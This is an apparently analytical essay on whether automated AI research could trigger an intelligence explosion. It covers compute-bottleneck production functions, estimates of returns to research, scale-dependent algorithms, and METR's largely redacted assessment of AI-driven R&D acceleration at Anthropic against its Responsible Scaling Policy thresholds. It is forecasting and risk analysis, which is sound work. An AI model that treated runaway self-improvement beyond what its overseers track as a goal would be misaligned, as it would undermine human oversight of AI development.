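Conversely, loss can improve without a matching gain in measured ability. OpenAI's loss has broken its trend in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's index has. In a note of 5 December, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. For example, if the new models are much better predictors but benefit less from reasoning at length, their benchmark scores could stay on the old trend. If METR's hypothesis is right, the scores might rise quickly once developers learn to use the new models better. Alternatively, further gains in predicting OpenAI's code may add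 less to what the models can do.

At the recent pace, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 in about five or six months, instead of about three years at the old pace. Pachocki expects transformative abilities at that level but has not described them precisely enough for a good test. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by observing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers could answer him by writing down, before they train a model with a loss of 0.70, what they expect it to be able to do.

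## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion

AI progress can keep accelerating without human help only if AI's own research labour can sustain it. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, but testing their ideas also requires chips. The crux is whether progress would keep accelerating if research labour became practically unlimited while computing power stayed the same. It might instead run into a compute bottleneck, a limit on research speed set by the computing power available for experiments and training.

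A stall would count against Kokotajlo's forecast and support Erdil's doubts about an explosion driven by software alone, because any further speed-up would require new chips and data centres, which take years to build.

The supply of labour could certainly grow enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They count 500,000 tokens as one day's work by a researcher, based on how much text models produced in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If models were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, those chips could do the work of

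10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers,

give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate leaves no chips for serving customers, however, and it doesn't cover the experiments that 20 million researchers would want to run.

### A formula for the bottleneck

Both sides have argued with a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

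Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of research, K is computing power and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its present level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much research now depends on computing power rather than labour. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. When ρ is negative, research needs both, and the further ρ is below zero, the sooner extra labour becomes useless without more computing power. "Constant" in the name means ρ is assumed to stay the same however lopsided the mix becomes.

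Suppose the weights are equal (α = 0.5), computing power stays at its present level (K = 1) and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, and the labour term disappears. Even unlimited labour can therefore speed up research by at most

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5⁻⁵ = 32 times.

If ρ is −0.4, the limit is 0.5^−2.5, or about 6 times. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which has no limit. With equal weights, research speed then rises with the square root of labour.

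| Research labour | Speed if ρ = 0 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 times | 100 | 15 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about an explosion that would fit ten years of progress into six months, so research would have to run 20 times as fast as now. Whether it could depends on ρ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for computing power. If ρ is −0.4, that speed is impossible. If ρ is −0.2, it requires 100,000 times today's labour. For a company with 2,000 researchers, the 20 million AI researchers would provide only 10,000 times today's labour.

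### Whether research pays for more research

A high speed doesn't guarantee acceleration, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Economists describe this with a second formula:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

A is the quality of the software, or how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and E is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and computing power is never short, doubling the quality of the software doubles research effort. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the return to research effort, r = λ/β, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

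Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the economist Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but that the 90% interval for one field runs from 0.4 to 2.7. With the average values of λ and β, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, the average λ is 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic, and they have more confidence in r, the ratio of λ to β, than in either number.

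That calculation leaves out computing power. In the Cobb–Douglas case, a fixed stock of chips dilutes each gain in labour, so E grows only as fast as A^(1−α), and progress accelerates only if

(1 − α) × r > 1.

With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of computing power closer to two thirds, based on what OpenAI spent on research chips and salaries in 2024. That weight divides their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. If ρ is negative, research effort has a ceiling, and no value of r can keep progress accelerating forever unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

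*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides the return to research into two parts. One covers gains in efficiency, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, and the other covers gains in capability, which let AI do more of the research tasks. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. An explosion occurs in 49% of the paper's simulations. The model deliberately leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so a real bottleneck there would lower that figure.

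Current systems probably fall short of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that this threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain for Mythos, which is probably too high. Even that comes to only 9% a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09) when spread over the 16 points Claude had gained since a model that gave no clear benefit. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the threshold could easily be wrong because its inputs are so uncertain.

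### Opposite answers from the same four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected yearly figures on staff, wages, training compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had only 27 observations because some of the companies are young.

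They inferred the answer from what the companies bought. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), adding labour alone can raise output without limit if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu first measured computing power directly and estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace chips. They then measured it in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of times a company's research chips could repeat its largest training run, and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is within the margin of error of zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

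The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing power became far cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that it seemed to be replacing labour. But the largest training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as they would if they could not do without them.

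The direct measure fails one check. If raw computing power were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The near-frontier measure also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance for every company and year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

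The direct estimate is also sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. Another method lowers σ to 0.89, just low enough to imply a bottleneck. The bottleneck would be mild, since ρ is then about −0.12 and the ceiling with equal weights is over 300 times today's speed. All of these figures describe human researchers, whose numbers grew two- or threefold a year, so we can't infer from them what would happen if labour grew ten-thousandfold.

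### The case that the bottleneck is weak or arrives late

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives many reasons to doubt the bottleneck. It responds to a post by Epoch AI, which noted that labour and capital in American manufacturing have a ρ of about −0.4. The post argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates for the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would mean ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

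Davidson thinks these figures are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and nobody has tested the formula over a change of several thousandfold. They also reflect the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers cleverer or faster. Studies of longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero, possibly because firms eventually reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Reorganising takes human managers years, but fast-thinking AI researchers might do it in weeks.

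Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because a company with unlimited brilliant researchers could choose its experiments better, run them on smaller models, stop the failures early and optimise every piece of code. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and expects that in this range the bottleneck would matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests it could matter sooner. At 10,000 times today's labour, research runs 100 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 15 times as fast if it is −0.2.

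Davidson also argues that better algorithms allow more experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms make the largest training runs more powerful without making room for more of them. Davidson replies that software progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips can run has fallen because training runs outgrew the chip supply. This reply is strong if researchers' discoveries produced that progress, but much weaker if it came from the growth of training runs.

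The ceilings also depend on α, which Davidson assumes is 0.5. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6, a value that Davidson rejects as implausible. If its weight is one third, the ceiling is 243. In principle, the weights can be estimated from a company's budget, because a company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. But Cunningham and colleagues looked for public figures on what AI companies spend on running AI for their own research and found none. A budget from 2024 would also be a poor guide, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

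In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software by five orders of magnitude within a year. That is more than ten years of normal progress if software usually becomes three times as efficient each year. In 2025, before his November 2026 update, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance to almost the same event. Ho's figure falls inside Davidson's range, so the debate may be over whether the probability of an explosion is nearer one in seven or one in three, rather than whether an explosion is possible.

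By September 2026 Davidson had endorsed a more cautious position in a paper written with Chan, senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They say an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments must do so.

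### Improvements that work only in large training runs

Researchers measure the value of a better training method by the computing power it saves. A method with a gain of 3 matches the old one's performance with a third of the computing power. Some methods give the same gain whatever the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range and helped both small and large networks. Other methods are scale-dependent, meaning their gain grows with the size of the training run. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, did little for the small models its inventors tested it on in 2019, but became important when models grew.

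In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which kind of method produced past progress. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and found that all the changes they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient at that scale. Including gains reported in other papers, the total was still less than 100 times.

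Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, an earlier kind of language network, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a better level. If that trend is extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, switching to transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 350. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 when they learned to use more data for a given size of model, a change that also matters more in large runs. All other improvements together gave a factor of 2.6. Counted in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for.

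If this is right, fixed computing power would hold back an explosion even if experiments were free. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case in which

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Let T be 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to a million adds nothing until someone builds more chips. Such methods are also hard to discover without large runs, because they look unimpressive in small ones. An automated researcher with little computing power might try the next transformer and discard it.

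Scale-dependence would also mean that estimates of r are too high, because they attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers' work. It would undermine Davidson's reply about near-frontier experiments too, since growth in training runs may explain why software progress kept up while those experiments became scarcer.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. He also notes that models improved a great deal in the year before he wrote, although training compute hardly grew. He suspects that better data explains this improvement more easily.

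Developers may also have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large runs. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that get more out of small ones. Some evidence suggests that such methods exist. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have cut the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 since 2019, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these gains apply to small models. It was also already a transformer, so none of the gains come from the switch from LSTMs.

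Scale-dependence could even help an intelligence explosion that starts late enough. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that each increase in computing power makes previously useless methods useful. Automated researchers who began with 100,000 times today's training compute might then find many improvements that nobody has tried. Past rates of progress would be a poor guide to how fast they would advance, and could be either too high or too low.

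### Three experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that more theory and more statistical analysis of old data will yield little more progress, and that researchers should run experiments. They propose three kinds.

| Experiment | Result that would favour an explosion | Result that would favour a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Give research teams computing budgets chosen at random | Teams with small budgets find nearly as many improvements | Teams with small budgets find few, however much labour they have |
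| Separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms | Most gains come from algorithms, or from data that AI can produce | Most gains come from data that only people or slow real-world trials can supply |
| Try the same improvements in small and large training runs | Gains in small runs carry over to large ones | The important gains appear only in large runs |

The random budgets would give the most direct evidence on ρ. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted this experiment done, in a version that varies labour as well as computing power, but described it as expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, which is possible with current systems. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

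The formula implies that asking about a doubling of labour reveals little about ρ. With equal weights, twice the labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 if ρ is 0, 1.40 if it is −0.2 and 1.38 if it is −0.4. No survey and hardly any trial could tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, the factors differ much more, at 10, 6 and 3.9. No company could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many agents. The result would then depend on how useful today's agents are as well as on how scarce computing power is, so the company would have to repeat the trial as agents improved.

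METR came fairly close to such a trial in July 2026, when it let agents spend increasing amounts of money on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements on the same task at about $2,500 for each 1% of speed. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop with current agents. It can't be used to estimate ρ, because a single budget covered both the agents' running costs and their experiments. The continued human progress suggests that the agents were limited by a lack of ideas rather than a lack of computing power.

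In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Jerry Han report a first result for the experiment on data. They found that data had mattered more than model design. The oldest dataset in the study held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The makers of the newest drew on the whole web and trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model.

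Ho and Whitfill had expected a result like Patel and Han's to make an explosion less likely, but automated researchers could do much of the work on data. They might still have to wait for laboratory experiments in fields such as biology. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion without stopping it. Patel and Han's result also weakens the argument from scale-dependent algorithms, unless the value of good data depends on scale too. It may, since a paper cited in the notes on scale-dependence found that filtering data helps small training runs, but that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han's models were small, so someone needs to repeat the comparison with larger ones.

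Gundlach and colleagues have run the test across scales at the bottom of the range. The results were mixed. Most of the individual improvements carried over from one size to the next, as Davidson would hope, but those improvements contributed little. Only companies that can afford frontier training runs can do the test at the top of the range. They could do it with current systems, and they must already know a good deal about the answer, because they try changes on small models before they commit to a large run. One of the researchers who trained GPT-4.5 has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. No company had published a systematic comparison when Cunningham and colleagues listed the missing data they wanted, which included measurements of the same improvements at several sizes.

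## METR's measurement of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI companies hold much of the data that could settle the dispute about computing power, and most of the evidence on the more basic question of how much AI helps the people who develop it. The usual measure is uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Outsiders had to rely on small trials, staff surveys and counts of code until November 2026, when METR published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal records.

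### The evidence before November 2026

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

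The participants therefore thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown is no longer a good guide to AI's effect on speed, because the study used models from early 2025 and the participants knew their code unusually well. The overestimate is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

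METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the new data in its February progress report (METR, 2026). Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and AI presumably helps a lot with those tasks. This problem made the gain harder to measure as the tools improved.

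Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. A preliminary look at some respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

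In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. Reviewing the report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found that the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking in its argument that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

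Counts of code look more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that researchers do other things besides programming. If programming took up 30% of their time and became eight times as fast, while nothing else changed, they would work only

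1 / (0.7 + 0.3/8) ≈ 1.4 times as fast.

AI also helps with other parts of the job, so the real figure may be higher. METR's note *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* argues that the gain is large but well below eightfold.

One person in the debate had said in advance what a large uplift would mean, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), a response to Anthropic's claim about its Mythos model. The post counted an uplift as fourfold only if AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours in each hour, meetings included, but without any AI. It called this very unlikely, but its title said that a fourfold uplift would call for radically shorter timelines. This made uplift a declared crux about when powerful AI will arrive, though not directly about takeoff speed.

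### The assessment

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

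METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to, but it learned when each one became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026) considers these dates especially useful in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A model can help with research for months before its public release, and some models are never released. A graph that plots models by release date can therefore show progress too late or miss it completely.

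The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the results that Bot Mutiny reports.

| Calculation | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
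| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent acceleration look bigger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the figure for Anthropic alone the better guide. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised nearly the opposite concern about Mythos, that Anthropic may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks. Such a bias would affect the growth rate if the bias grew over time, but not if it stayed constant.

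Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out, because several of them continue the steeper line. A jump at Mythos followed by a somewhat less steep rise still fits the data.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

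### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers make faster progress. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, its analysis of bottlenecks, and a wide range of other evidence that progress had sped up. METR had seen figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each, along with Anthropic's analyses of uplift and its forecasts for a future model.

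The graph of the index is therefore the part of the case that METR was free to publish, and the full case may be stronger. It may also be less clear-cut. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. The 80% figure is the judgment of people who saw the data, and nobody else can reproduce it.

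There is some reason to trust that judgment, because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that they were surprised, because Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier.

Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in the public version of its August risk report. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below twofold but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 using one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

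The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

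### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour, because progress also depends on other things. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, estimated how much more labour would be needed.

She starts from the usual way of adding up the sources of progress:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers.

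Compute multipliers are improvements in method that let the same chips achieve more. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers have to account for the whole acceleration. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from them. For total progress to double, they must now improve

1 + 1/s times as fast.

That is 3 times as fast if they used to provide half of all progress, and 2.5 times if they provided two thirds. Cotra gives the same range of roughly 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

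She next assumes the Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and computing power, so the speed of finding multipliers rises with the square root of labour. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

Her last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Six months at 2.5 times the old pace uses up fifteen months' worth of ideas, so researchers reach harder problems nine months early. The number of human researchers has not grown to match, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift needed today is about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower figures plausible. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is close to the strict definition in the Redwood post, and tenfold is far above the fourfold uplift that the post called very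 unlikely in April.

Her result is sensitive to each assumption. The table shows the labour required before the last adjustment, with two weights for computing power. Ho and Whitfill derived the higher weight from OpenAI's spending in 2024.

| Speed-up in finding multipliers | Labour needed if computing power has a weight of one half | Labour needed if its weight is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
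| 2.5 times | 6 times | 16 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |

The size of the acceleration matters at least as much. Suppose progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, as in METR's calculation with all developers, and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have made progress 1.32 times as fast. If multipliers used to provide half of progress, AI would have to make them improve 1.64 times as fast, which takes about 2.7 times the labour (1.64²). The published figures are therefore compatible with anything from a moderate to an enormous uplift.

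Cotra finds support for her estimate in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12x. This support is weaker than it looks because staff may overestimate their uplift. If they overestimate by the same factor as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure is 8x. In April, staff reported 4x, while Greenblatt estimated 1.6x. If he was right and staff still overestimate by the same factor, the true figure is about 5x.

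Researchers can become ten times as fast only if the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up took less than a tenth of their time before. Deciding what to test, discussing results and waiting for experiments could easily take more than that. Cotra could reply, perhaps rightly, that AI also improves those decisions and saves work that would have led nowhere, but the uplift would then depend on AI's judgment as well as on how fast it writes code.

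### What this implies about an explosion

Cotra calls the acceleration dramatic in the title of her post, and adds in the subtitle that if it compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is a separate question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two lessons people could draw from METR's findings. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

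Davidson updated strongly towards the first. He concluded that AI was better at research and improving faster than he had realised, and that both bring full automation closer. In a version published six days later, he added that this conclusion takes METR's report at face value, and that the speed-up might come from better programming help rather than better research.

His update towards an explosion was moderate. He breaks the feedback loop into three links and asks what the report adds to the evidence on each:

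more capable AI → more research labour → more research effort → more capable AI.

Davidson thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in the index seems to have produced a large increase in labour. This is the link that depends most on the redacted evidence, since outsiders can't check why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration.

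A rough calculation suggests that the link may still be too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, and they counted 16 points of useful progress up to Mythos. dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If the two indexes use the same units, Claude would have gained about 14 more points by October, for a total of 30. A tenfold uplift spread over 30 points is a gain of only 8% a point, because 1.08³⁰ ≈ 10. Progress since April looks stronger. Going from Greenblatt's 1.6 to Cotra's 10 in half a year would mean about 13% a point, close to the threshold. These figures are very uncertain, but they show that a tenfold uplift does not have to mean an explosion.

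A shortage of computing power would show up in the link from labour to effort. The growth of computing power has not accelerated, so on the strictest view of the bottleneck, extra labour alone should have made little difference. Davidson concludes that the rough doubling in the pace of progress rules this view out. A bottleneck could still become serious later, which he always considered more plausible. He thinks it is also still possible that many improvements only work in ever larger training runs, although METR did not find a bottleneck ahead, which is some evidence against that.

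This inference requires a separate measure of labour. Cotra's tenfold uplift isn't one, because she reached it by assuming that computing power is never a hard limit. The staff's twelvefold estimate is independent, and using it in the standard production function with equal weights gives the following results.

| Speed-up in finding multipliers with 12 times the labour | Implied ρ | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
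|---|---|---|
| 2 times | −0.8 | 2.3 times |
| 2.5 times | −0.4 | 4.8 times |
| 3 times | −0.2 | About 40 times |

The further ρ is below zero, the harder it is for labour to replace computing power. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 therefore fits both research that has almost reached its maximum speed and research that could still become more than ten times faster. Davidson is right that the strictest view fails if AI labour caused the acceleration, but a limit just above the present speed would fit the same data. The limit would be higher if staff have exaggerated their uplift, because less labour would then have produced the same result. It would also be higher if they have had to solve harder problems to keep up the pace.

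Davidson made a small update on the last link, from effort to capability. Some recent progress came from new opportunities, such as reinforcement learning, rather than greater effort. He argues that the less of the acceleration someone credits to AI labour, the more they should raise their estimate of how much progress research effort yields. That holds for the past year but is weaker evidence about the future, since a new training method can bring a burst of easy gains that researchers then use up.

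Davidson concludes that whether an explosion happens "still could go either way." He is less confident that one will happen than the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecast after the report. He adds that even without an explosion, fully automated research would probably make progress two to three times as fast, and that people are not ready for that either.

### The sceptical case

Six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) quantified the sceptics' case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculated that the feedback loop of AI improving itself would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, and he expected progress to be incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology.

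Naam based this partly on AI doing worse at real research than at benchmarks. He argued that even impressive levels of AI use, such as the amount of work it does inside companies, bring sharply diminishing returns in progress. Each further step takes exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find, so developers may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and argued that OpenAI's data showed that the loop was weak.

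Cotra and Naam agree that AI's contribution has to grow just to keep progress steady, and Cotra's tenfold figure includes an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They disagree about how large that contribution already is. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, a loop five times too weak would raise productivity by 3% per point, which multiplies it by about 2.4 over the 30 points that Claude has gained. This is close to the 2.7 that follows from METR's lowest headline estimate, and far below Cotra's ten. Naam's own model may not translate exactly to this scale, but his conclusion looks reasonable at the bottom of METR's range, while at the middle it seems to put AI's contribution much too low.

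METR's main estimate counts against one of Naam's indicators, because progress at Anthropic had accelerated, though one doubling is not runaway acceleration. Naam had also written that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needed better data. He has since pointed to company records in which the length of real tasks that AI can do grew more slowly than benchmark scores would imply.

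METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist, who credits Anthropic's acceleration to a late boost from reasoning training. METR thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. But the pace has been roughly steady since then, so if AI causes most of the acceleration now and did not at first, the effect of the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. This is possible, and Cotra's point about harder problems is a reason to expect some fading, but a single lasting boost explains the public graph more simply. METR's redacted evidence may well support the AI explanation, but people who haven't seen it have no strong reason to abandon the simpler one.

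Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that if AI were nearly doubling progress at Anthropic, it should have a large effect at OpenAI too, since the two companies' models are close in capability. According to OpenAI's published data, its researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

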